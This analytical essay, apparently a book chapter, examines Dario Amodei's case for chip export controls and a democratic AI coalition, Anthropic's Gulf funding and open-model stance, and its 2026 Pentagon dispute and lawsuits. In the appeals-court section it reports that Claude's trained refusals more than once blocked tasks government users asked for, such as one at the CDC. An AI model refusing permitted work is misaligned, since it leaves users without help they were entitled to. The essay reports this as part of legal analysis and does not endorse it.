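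Amodei hoped the plan, if it worked, would lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. The plan leaves little room for the two sides to negotiate as equals, since an autocracy can only accept the coalition's terms or fall further behind.

### What DeepSeek changed

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to American ones at what looked like a tiny fraction of the cost. Many people concluded that chip controls had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they now mattered more.

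Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was already falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's model was close to American models seven to ten months older, so its low cost roughly fit that trend. He also argued that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the same amount or more to train a smarter model, rather than buying fewer chips, because a smarter model is worth so much. He expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion. He thought smugglers might be able to hide a trade of that size but would struggle to hide one of $10 billion or $100 billion.

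Amodei wrote that if China got millions of chips, it and the United States would both have what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. If China didn't get the chips, he wrote, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. They might turn that temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI. In a footnote he added that the aim was to prevent military dominance, and that China should still get AI's medical and economic benefits.

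404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summed this up as a preference for living under all-powerful AI that is American-owned rather than Chinese-owned. That summary is unfriendly but close to accurate, because Amodei's essay said much about why an unchecked China would be dangerous and almost nothing about what would check the United States.

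Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), a policy paper that Amodei did not sign, gave a figure of 12 to 24 months for the lead over China. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei described how the coalition would work. Members would trade chips freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and later admit less natural partners that met its standards. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

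### How a lead is supposed to buy safety

Amodei also believes that AI could escape human control or help someone start a pandemic. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he explained why he wants to win an AI race rather than oppose one, despite these fears.

He argued that nobody can stop the technology, because the recipe is simple and the rewards are enormous. If democracies paused, autocracies would carry on, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement with them. Yet developers need time to test their models and correct what they find, and a close race takes that time away. Anthropic made the same point in its May paper, predicting that if Chinese companies drew level, American ones would rush out models without prudent checks and governments would hesitate to regulate. But democracies can withhold chips without China's consent. That would slow the autocracies by a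 few years and give democracies a "buffer" that they could "spend" on building AI more carefully, while laws and industry standards restrained competition between companies within the democracies.

This is a better argument than the usual one, in which the race with China is a reason to drop precautions. But it works only if the lead lasts, someone uses it to take more care, and the government that has it behaves well.

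On the first condition, the evidence about chips is more encouraging for Amodei than the evidence about models. Anthropic cites an analysis predicting that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet in the same paper, Anthropic describes the lead of American models only as "at least several months". It attributes the small lead to smuggling, the renting of chips in foreign data centres (which American export law doesn't cover), and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Federal prosecutors had charged three people, including a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, more than twice the value of the chips that DeepSeek reportedly had.

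The estimate of 12 to 24 months therefore assumes that governments will close gaps they have so far left open. Even then, Amodei doesn't think a delay of more than a few years is possible, because China will eventually make its own chips. If powerful AI takes ten years to arrive, the delay will have ended by then, and the controls won't provide extra time for safety when the danger is greatest. Amodei says he would still withhold the chips, because selling them would only help China in the meantime.

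Using the lead over China to develop AI more cautiously is the weakest part of Amodei's plan. Anthropic would still face competition from OpenAI and Google, and its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, binds no other company. Amodei wants legislation to address this. In his June essay, he called for mandatory testing by outside experts of models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. Congress would have to pass such a law before the lead ran out, but Amodei wrote in January that American policymakers had largely rejected his proposals on both chips and regulation.

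Using a lead to slow down also conflicts with making it permanent. A country that slowed down would normally expect its lead to shrink, but in the good scenario of Anthropic's May paper, the American lead is still growing in 2028. The process that Amodei thinks could make a lead durable, AI building better AI, is one of the four dangers he wants regulators to test for. A government that cared mainly about staying ahead would have a strong reason to allow that research.

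### The danger from democracies

Amodei takes the third condition more seriously than his critics sometimes acknowledge. *The Adolescence of Technology* ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors who might use AI to seize power, followed by democracies with advanced AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Amodei admitted that it was "somewhat awkward" to say this about AI companies as the head of one.

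He reasoned that repression has always needed many people to carry it out, and some of them refuse, whereas a drone army or an automated surveillance system needs very few. He also noted that the safeguards that stop democratic governments from turning their armies and spies on their own citizens were already eroding in some countries. He compared an AI-armed democracy to an immune system, which the body needs but which can attack it. His rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way that doesn't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

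By that rule, mass surveillance of a government's own citizens and mass propaganda are never acceptable. He was less strict about fully autonomous weapons, because they could help defend a country like Ukraine, but he feared a world with too few "fingers on the button". He doubted that existing law was enough. He wrote that it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation held in public. No agency could have analyzed so many conversations before, but AI could use them to work out most citizens' loyalties.

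In June 2026 Amodei proposed banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and ending the government's bulk purchases of Americans' personal data. He also wanted anyone facing government action to have access to AI as capable as the government's own. Nationalism does not easily explain these proposals, because they would restrict the government of the country whose lead he wants to protect.

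Amodei's coalition has no way to discipline its strongest member. Members must reject AI-powered repression, but each would keep "full authority over its own affairs", and the other members would depend on the United States for chips and models. The June order against Anthropic's models showed that dependence. It came the day after Amodei published his essay, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). He had just asked for a government power to block models, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Officials instead used existing export powers. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes what followed as a "fragile truce".

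### Huang on chips and open models

The best-known opponent of Amodei's chip policy is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips affected. In May 2025 Huang called the export controls a failure, saying they had greatly reduced Nvidia's share of the Chinese market and encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He argued that America wins when developers everywhere, including in China, build on American technology. The National (2026) reports that Nvidia and Microsoft thought the strict rules Anthropic defended would harm American influence.

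Amodei answered in his January essay that selling the chips is like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He made the same comparison at Davos that month, according to TBPN Digest (2026). The comparison is unfair to Huang, since chips have many peaceful uses. Amodei's more serious reply is that China is determined to make its own chips whatever America does, so selling to it will not make it dependent on American ones. Anthropic supports this in its May paper by pointing out that Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the controls. That is good evidence that the controls did not start China's effort, but they may have intensified it.

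Much of the disagreement is about timescale. Huang is concerned with which country's technology the world will use for decades. Amodei thinks the next few years will be decisive, and if he is right, losing the Chinese market later matters little. If progress slows, Huang's argument becomes much stronger, because the United States will have given up customers and created a competitor for a brief advantage.

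Their dispute has also been personal. In Paris in June 2025, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and that Amodei considered AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang thought AI was safer developed in the open. Amodei denied ever saying that only Anthropic should build AI and called Huang's description an outrageous lie.

The argument about openness resumed on a larger scale on 24 July 2026, when, according to The State of AI, 25 companies published a letter urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign it, and some people accused the company of quietly lobbying for restrictions to hobble its Chinese competitors. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Outlines its Position on Open-Weight AI* (2026) names Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta among the letter's backers.

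Amodei replied three days later in an essay that Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that harmless ones were a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not address his main fear, that China would train a model in secret and give it to its army. Such a ban was also unlikely to stop criminals, because it would apply to legitimate businesses. He called instead for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

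Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei agreed with the letter that open models can widen access and competition, but rejected its claim that wide access favours defenders over attackers. He expected the opposite in biology, because an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it could take years.

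Amodei's position could have a similar effect to a ban on the strongest open models, though it is not a ban. He says developers find it very hard to put guardrails on an open model and cannot withdraw it once it is released. A company can add monitoring to a dangerous closed model and try to pass the test, but it may have no way to get an equally dangerous open model to pass. Amodei hasn't decided the result in advance, since he says tests should settle how risky open models are and mentions research into making them safer. He also wants the testing to be global, and thinks China might join because it has no interest in a biological attack either.

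### Regulatory capture and the arms race

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the bluntest charge of self-interest in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The term usually means that an industry controls its own regulator, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening politicians into passing rules that would burden start-ups more than itself.

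Anthropic has a good answer about small companies. It supported California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers to disclose their safety practices, and Amodei points out that neither applies to companies with annual revenue under $500 million. The answer is less complete for the compulsory tests he proposed in 2026. A threshold based on computing power would exempt most start-ups, but not a young company trying to overtake Anthropic at the frontier, the kind of competitor an established company has most reason to fear.

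Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns against the development of superintelligence, argues that the entente strategy is against America's own security interests, regardless of its ethics. He thinks companies are closer to building AI smarter than people than to knowing how to control it, so the winner of the race would be unable to control what it had built, and everyone would lose. He has also written that people who want to "race to superintelligence safely" typically begin by calling superintelligence inevitable and conclude that their own group had better build it. That describes Amodei's reasoning quite well, and Altman's in 2015.

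Amodei shares much of Tegmark's fear, and they disagree mainly about whether governments could agree to stop. Amodei thinks they couldn't check each other's compliance. But his own policy depends on the United States and its allies tracking chips well enough to keep millions of them out of China. Some of the same methods could probably be used to verify a treaty limiting the largest training runs. Withholding chips is still easier, because it doesn't require China's consent, which a treaty would need and might not get. Amodei's argument supports the claim that a treaty would be hard to negotiate, but it is a weaker case against trying.

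The coalition could also make a treaty harder to reach. Chinese leaders who read that democracies want "robust military superiority" and the isolation of their "worst adversaries" have a reason to speed up. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* makes this criticism in its title. Anthropic replies that China's government already sees AI as a strategic competition and is equipping its army for one. It also says it supports talks with Chinese experts on safety and expects them to go better if America has a large lead. That may be true of talks in which China wants something from America, but it is less likely if Beijing sees the lead as a threat and decides it must catch up before it negotiates.

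### What Anthropic gains

Export controls and action against distillation would help Anthropic's business. In the good scenario of its May paper, Chinese AI companies have no significant market outside a small group of autocracies, so American companies would share almost all the rest. Action against distillation would protect models that Anthropic has spent billions to develop. Chip controls may make chips easier for Anthropic to get, since Chinese buyers would no longer compete for the same supply. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company spends at least $1.25 billion a month on computing power. Amodei wrote in July that protecting American companies from competition "has never been my goal", but he did not deny that some of his policies would have that effect.

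Several facts count against a purely commercial explanation. According to TBPN Digest, Amodei said at Davos that Anthropic had almost never lost a business customer to a Chinese model, so in early 2026 he had little to gain immediately from hurting Chinese companies. He was also attacking the sales policy of Nvidia, which makes chips Anthropic needs and had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. A chief executive interested only in profit would probably have lobbied for the same rules more quietly.

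His record under two governments is better evidence still. He argued for denying chips to China under Biden, whose government agreed with him, and kept doing so under Trump, whose administration was more willing to sell. In January 2026 he wrote that Anthropic tried to be "a policy actor and not a political one" and would keep its views whatever the administration. He added that many people had warned him that speaking out could bring unfavourable treatment, but that Anthropic's value had risen more than sixfold in the year it had been speaking out. He meant this to encourage other companies, but it also makes his outspokenness weaker evidence that he was sacrificing anything, at least for the period before the Pentagon punished Anthropic a few weeks later for refusing its terms on military use.

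Amodei's tone has been more flexible than his policy. He writes that Anthropic looks for points of agreement with the administration and says so when it agrees. In June 2026 he was "grateful" for Trump's executive order on AI, and in July he quoted Vice President JD Vance in support of his own case. Anthropic's May 2026 paper goes further, praising Trump's efforts to export American AI and calling the year a "breakaway opportunity for American AI", whereas *Machines of Loving Grace* is about democracies in general. Anthropic seems to have adapted its vocabulary to Washington while keeping a position on chips that Washington often disliked. Sincere conviction explains that position better than commercial interest or flattery does, although Anthropic can profit from it.

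### Chinese customers and Gulf investors

In September 2025 Anthropic applied the principle to its own sales, at its own expense. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced that the company would stop serving any business more than half owned by companies from countries such as China, wherever that business operated. Anthropic said it was doing this because Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services. It added that they might use its models to build their own and compete with American and allied companies.

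No other American AI company had banned sales to Chinese-controlled firms, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) puts the possible effect on revenue "in the hundreds of millions" of dollars. The customers could presumably switch to a competitor the same day, so the loss was real. But the ban is only moderately good evidence of conviction, because Anthropic could afford the loss and the ban also made distillation harder.

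However, Anthropic also accepted money that week from the sovereign wealth fund of a hereditary monarchy. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reports that the company, which had just raised $13 billion, named the Qatar Investment Authority as a "significant" investor.

Amodei had prepared his staff for this in a message that July, which WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* quotes at length. He admitted that taking money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar would probably enrich "dictators" and said he was "not thrilled about it". But he said the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. He thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

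He still opposed building large AI training centres in the Gulf because he didn't want authoritarian governments to hold part of the supply chain, but he thought a "purely financial" investment would not give them that. He conceded that investors could gain "soft power" by promising more money later, and that the largest sums might be hard to get without accepting other conditions. He wrote that Anthropic should take what it could get without such conditions and "hold firm if they ask".

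Amodei expected to be accused of hypocrisy and argued in advance that it is consistent to want a rule for everyone, fail to get it and then reluctantly do what everyone else does. The logic is sound, since competitors would still have taken Gulf money if Anthropic alone had refused it. But the same reasoning would excuse almost anything that OpenAI or xAI did first, including building the Gulf data centres that Amodei opposed. It also doesn't fit the ban on Chinese-owned customers, which Anthropic adopted alone. The obvious difference is that the ban cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while refusing Gulf money could have cost billions. Amodei's principles seem to affect what Anthropic does, but he is less willing to follow them when he thinks they threaten its place at the frontier.

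The Gulf states have since become regular investors. Zawya reports that Qatar's fund joined three successive financing rounds. MGX, an Emirati fund, joined the two most recent, in February and May 2026. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, which makes it harder to treat the investments as purely financial.

Anthropic has not announced a large training centre in the region, so Amodei appears to have kept to the limit he set, though he has become milder about it. In his 2025 message, he recalled that Anthropic had "vociferously" opposed big data centres in the Middle East. In a footnote to his January 2026 essay, he acknowledged that there were arguments for building them in less democratic countries, especially if companies from democracies controlled them, and concluded only that "caution is warranted" with very large ones.

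## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to let the armed forces use its models for anything the law allows. Amodei had been urging democracies to seek military superiority through AI since 2024, but he refused to give up two restrictions on how the models could be used. Within days the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a supplier that endangers national security and that officials may bar from certain government work. As far as Anthropic knew, no American company had received that label before, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines. The Pentagon said no*.

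### How AI companies became military suppliers

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited military work until January 2024. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies in November 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025.

The fullest public account of Anthropic's military work is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the federal trial court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic entered this market early, and American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, its family of models, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret projects.

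In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four companies: OpenAI in June, then Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Anthropic's agreement had a two-year term.

In June 2025 the Army also commissioned four current and former technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the military software company Palantir; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. They would advise the Army part-time on using commercial technology and keep their ordinary jobs.

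By wearing the uniform, these four men publicly associated themselves with the armed forces, which many Silicon Valley executives would have avoided a few years earlier. But serving took little of their time, and several of them worked for companies that wanted military customers. None of the four ran a frontier AI company. By then, a military contract or a reserve commission brought money or standing and carried little risk, much less than turning down the Pentagon's terms, so neither is good evidence of patriotism.

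### Two exceptions to "all lawful uses"

Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and to carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system identifies a target and launches a strike by itself. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these prohibitions on military systems and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

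In autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing a new Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. His memo had a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War, a name that many of the documents use.)

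Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. Amodei told CBS News that the company accepted roughly 98 or 99 per cent of the uses the Pentagon wanted.

Amodei explained the exceptions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but his main point was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". His objection on weapons was therefore mostly about the limits of the product, while his objection on surveillance rested on a political judgement that the law was inadequate.

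### The deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, later described the meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said he had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

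He threatened that the Pentagon might designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and from anyone affiliated with the military, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The Act lets the government direct private companies to serve national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon would have to consider Claude both dangerous and indispensable.

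Amodei refused publicly two days later, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He began by saying that it was of "existential importance" for America and its fellow democracies to defend themselves with AI, and pointed out that Anthropic had put its models on the government's classified networks before any other frontier AI company did. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he thought a few uses could undermine democratic values or were beyond what the technology could safely do, and said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" allow them.

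On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He said nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He gave the Pentagon up to six months to move to "a better and more patriotic service".

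The talks continued even after Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael messaged Amodei about the draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received its designation letter the same day.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's post. Altman suggested that he had obtained the limits Amodei wanted. In a post that techyes reproduces, he wrote that two of OpenAI's most important principles were "prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force". He said that the Pentagon agreed with both and already reflected them in its law and policy, and that "we put them into our agreement".

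Yet the main clause, which OpenAI published in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", the permission Amodei had refused to give. OpenAI also relied on technical protections. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, where someone might build them into autonomous weapons. OpenAI would operate its own safety software, including programs called classifiers that detect forbidden uses.

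| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Many military uses, with named exceptions | All lawful purposes |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited even if lawful | Prohibited, according to Altman, in line with law and policy |
| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare prohibited | People responsible for the use of force, according to Altman |
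| Technical control by the company | No power to monitor or change a deployed model | OpenAI runs and updates its own safety software |

OpenAI (2026) argued that this gave its agreement more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. That is reasonable as a claim about technical control, but the contracts differ most on uses that are legal but objectionable. One such use is Amodei's January example of AI working out citizens' loyalties from recorded public conversations. Anthropic's terms would plainly forbid using Claude for this. OpenAI's clause would permit it unless the prohibition Altman described goes further than existing law, and he tied that prohibition to law and policy, which the government can change.

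The comparison with OpenAI also weakens the Pentagon's stated reason for fearing Anthropic. Michael's memo in support of the designation warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic had no means of doing that, whereas OpenAI had negotiated the right to run software that checks what the military does with its models. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more because OpenAI had accepted the clause, but that would be a judgement about the supplier's attitude rather than the technology.

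In a memo to his staff, which The Information published, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater" and said that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was "just straight up lies". He thought the government disliked Anthropic because it favoured regulation, had not supported Trump and had kept to its red lines. The memo strongly suggests that Amodei believed the two contracts differed in substance, but he was angry and writing about a competitor, so it is poor evidence of OpenAI's motives.

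OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. If Anthropic had accepted them, OpenAI would have lost its new advantage, so the request counts a little in Altman's favour. But he gave up nothing by asking, and he had already signed an agreement while Anthropic was losing its place. His conduct fits both an honest attempt to calm the dispute and opportunism.

None of the other frontier companies filed a brief in its own name in the Washington lawsuit that followed, though trade associations did. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in a personal capacity, along with retired officers and a group of Catholic theologians. The companies' leaders may have agreed with Hegseth, or they may have been deterred by what happened to Anthropic.

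### Two designations in two courts

Hegseth made the designations under two separate laws (Anthropic, 2026), and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code concerns the Pentagon's national security systems and defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Section 4713 of title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or deny its use.

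Anthropic filed both challenges on 9 March. The one under section 3252 went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, along with the company's complaints about Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. The one under section 4713 went to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, because Congress had reserved such challenges for that court.

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's ban and the first designation while the case continued. The order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers. By then the Justice Department had retreated from Hegseth's announcement. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that Justice Department lawyers told the court that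 military contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

In Washington, Anthropic asked the appeals court to suspend the second designation during the case, and three judges refused on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during the war with Iran. They did agree to hear the case quickly. After the ruling, civilian agencies could use Claude, but the second designation still kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts.

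Lin made her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Lin first considered the government's evidence, most of which came from Michael's four-page memo. Michael raised the possibility of "backdoors", but the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and it eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon no longer trusted the company. Michael had written that the risk grew because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".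 Lin took this as direct evidence that officials were punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly.

Lin also thought that officials who really feared sabotage would not have acted as these officials did before and after the designation. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national defence, and Michael had thought a deal was close. In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with strong hacking skills. News reports cited in her ruling said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to use the model.

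### The appeals court decides for the Pentagon

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Neomi Rao joined it, and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic had argued that the 2018 law targets hostile actors and that an openly stated licence term is not sabotage. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade association that backed Anthropic, explains that the majority rejected this by giving the statute's words their ordinary dictionary meanings. "Manipulate" could mean to control something skilfully, and "deny" could mean to decline to allow it. Neither word required a bad motive, so the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

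In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority concluded that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would work as it needed. The majority noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that such restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation.

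Both kinds of incident look less serious in Lin's account. One refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial version of Claude rather than the one built for national security work, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's role in it while talking to a software vendor. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Even apart from those incidents, the majority had a point that a company that trains values into a model can influence what it will do in ways a customer may find hard to predict, whatever the contract allows. But that is true of every frontier AI company, since they all train their models to refuse some requests.

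Henderson read the same words in the statute as a response to "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's definition would make a contractor a risk merely for being willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considered unreasonable. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the court's reliance on a dictionary and argues that Congress had different threats in mind. Henderson's reading fits the examples in the law better, since people normally hide sabotage and malicious functions. But Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law said "adversary", which helps the majority's case.

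The two courts contradict each other more directly on free speech. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument, which is mostly about timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay called for limits on AI weapons. Officials acted only when he refused the clause, so the majority concluded that the refusal must have been the cause. Lin answered a version of this argument in August, noting that the restrictions had also existed for two years without trouble and that the record contains no mention of a supply-chain risk before the disagreement became public.

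The timing doesn't show whether the government was reacting to Amodei's refusal or to his public criticism, because his statement of 26 February was both. The breadth of the punishment is more informative. Ending a contract is a natural response to a supplier who rejects its terms. But telling the housing finance regulator to stop using Claude, and every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic, did nothing to get the Pentagon a better contract. Those measures look like retaliation, as Lin found. The Washington judges were reviewing only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, and it is much more plausible that the contract dispute explains that measure. Henderson did not address whether it was retaliation, because she thought the statute decided the case.

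On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. On 20 November, with the petition still pending, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic therefore entered December with a victory against the wider ban, but the designation still kept it out of Pentagon work.

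### The export controls of June 2026

The export order of 12 June, which came between the two sets of rulings, took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The government lifted the order after about two weeks, and the models returned.

The Pentagon's designation affected what Anthropic could sell to the military. The export order affected Anthropic's ordinary business, so the company could not have avoided the damage by giving up government work. An executive considering whether to refuse a government demand has to take both kinds of power into account.

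### Who should decide

The government's argument about authority is stronger than its argument about sabotage. Americans elect a president to command the armed forces and a Congress to set limits on them. A company that forbids some lawful uses takes a share of that power without answering to voters. Hegseth wrote that the president and the people would decide the military's future, "not unelected tech executives". Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes a post in which Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made a similar argument. The majority in Washington agreed that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

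As a practical example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. A commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company's executives to decide, even though they may have meant this as flexibility. The problem would be worse if several suppliers each had their own list of exceptions.

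Anthropic replies that letting the military decide how to fight does not oblige a company to help with everything. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic was willing either to continue under the existing contract or to end it. If the Pentagon had ended it, officials would have kept all their authority and Anthropic would have lost a customer. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. The principle that elected officials make military decisions therefore justifies replacing Anthropic, but not stopping others from hiring it.

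That reply would be weaker if Anthropic were the only possible supplier, but in February Hegseth said he had many other vendors, and one of them signed within hours. Still, very few companies can build frontier models, and if all of them refused a lawful use, they would in effect be setting national policy. Amodei himself had in January named AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power.

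The argument about authority is also more convincing for surveillance than for weapons. A manufacturer often knows better than its customer when a product is likely to fail, and Hegseth had no obvious reason to believe that Claude could safely choose targets. Amodei had no such expertise about how much surveillance Americans should accept, and he was putting his own judgement above what the law allowed. In his defence, a practice can be lawful only because nobody in Congress foresaw it, and refusing to help gives lawmakers time to consider it. He was also withholding a power from the state without claiming it for himself, so his refusal is weak evidence of personal ambition.

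### What the refusal cost

Amodei refused knowing what Hegseth had threatened. Losing the contract, worth at most $200 million, would have hurt Anthropic far less than losing access to everyone affiliated with the military. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, are both military contractors. If officials had enforced Hegseth's ban as he announced it, Anthropic might have struggled to run its models at all.

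More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic after the announcements to express fear or doubt about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

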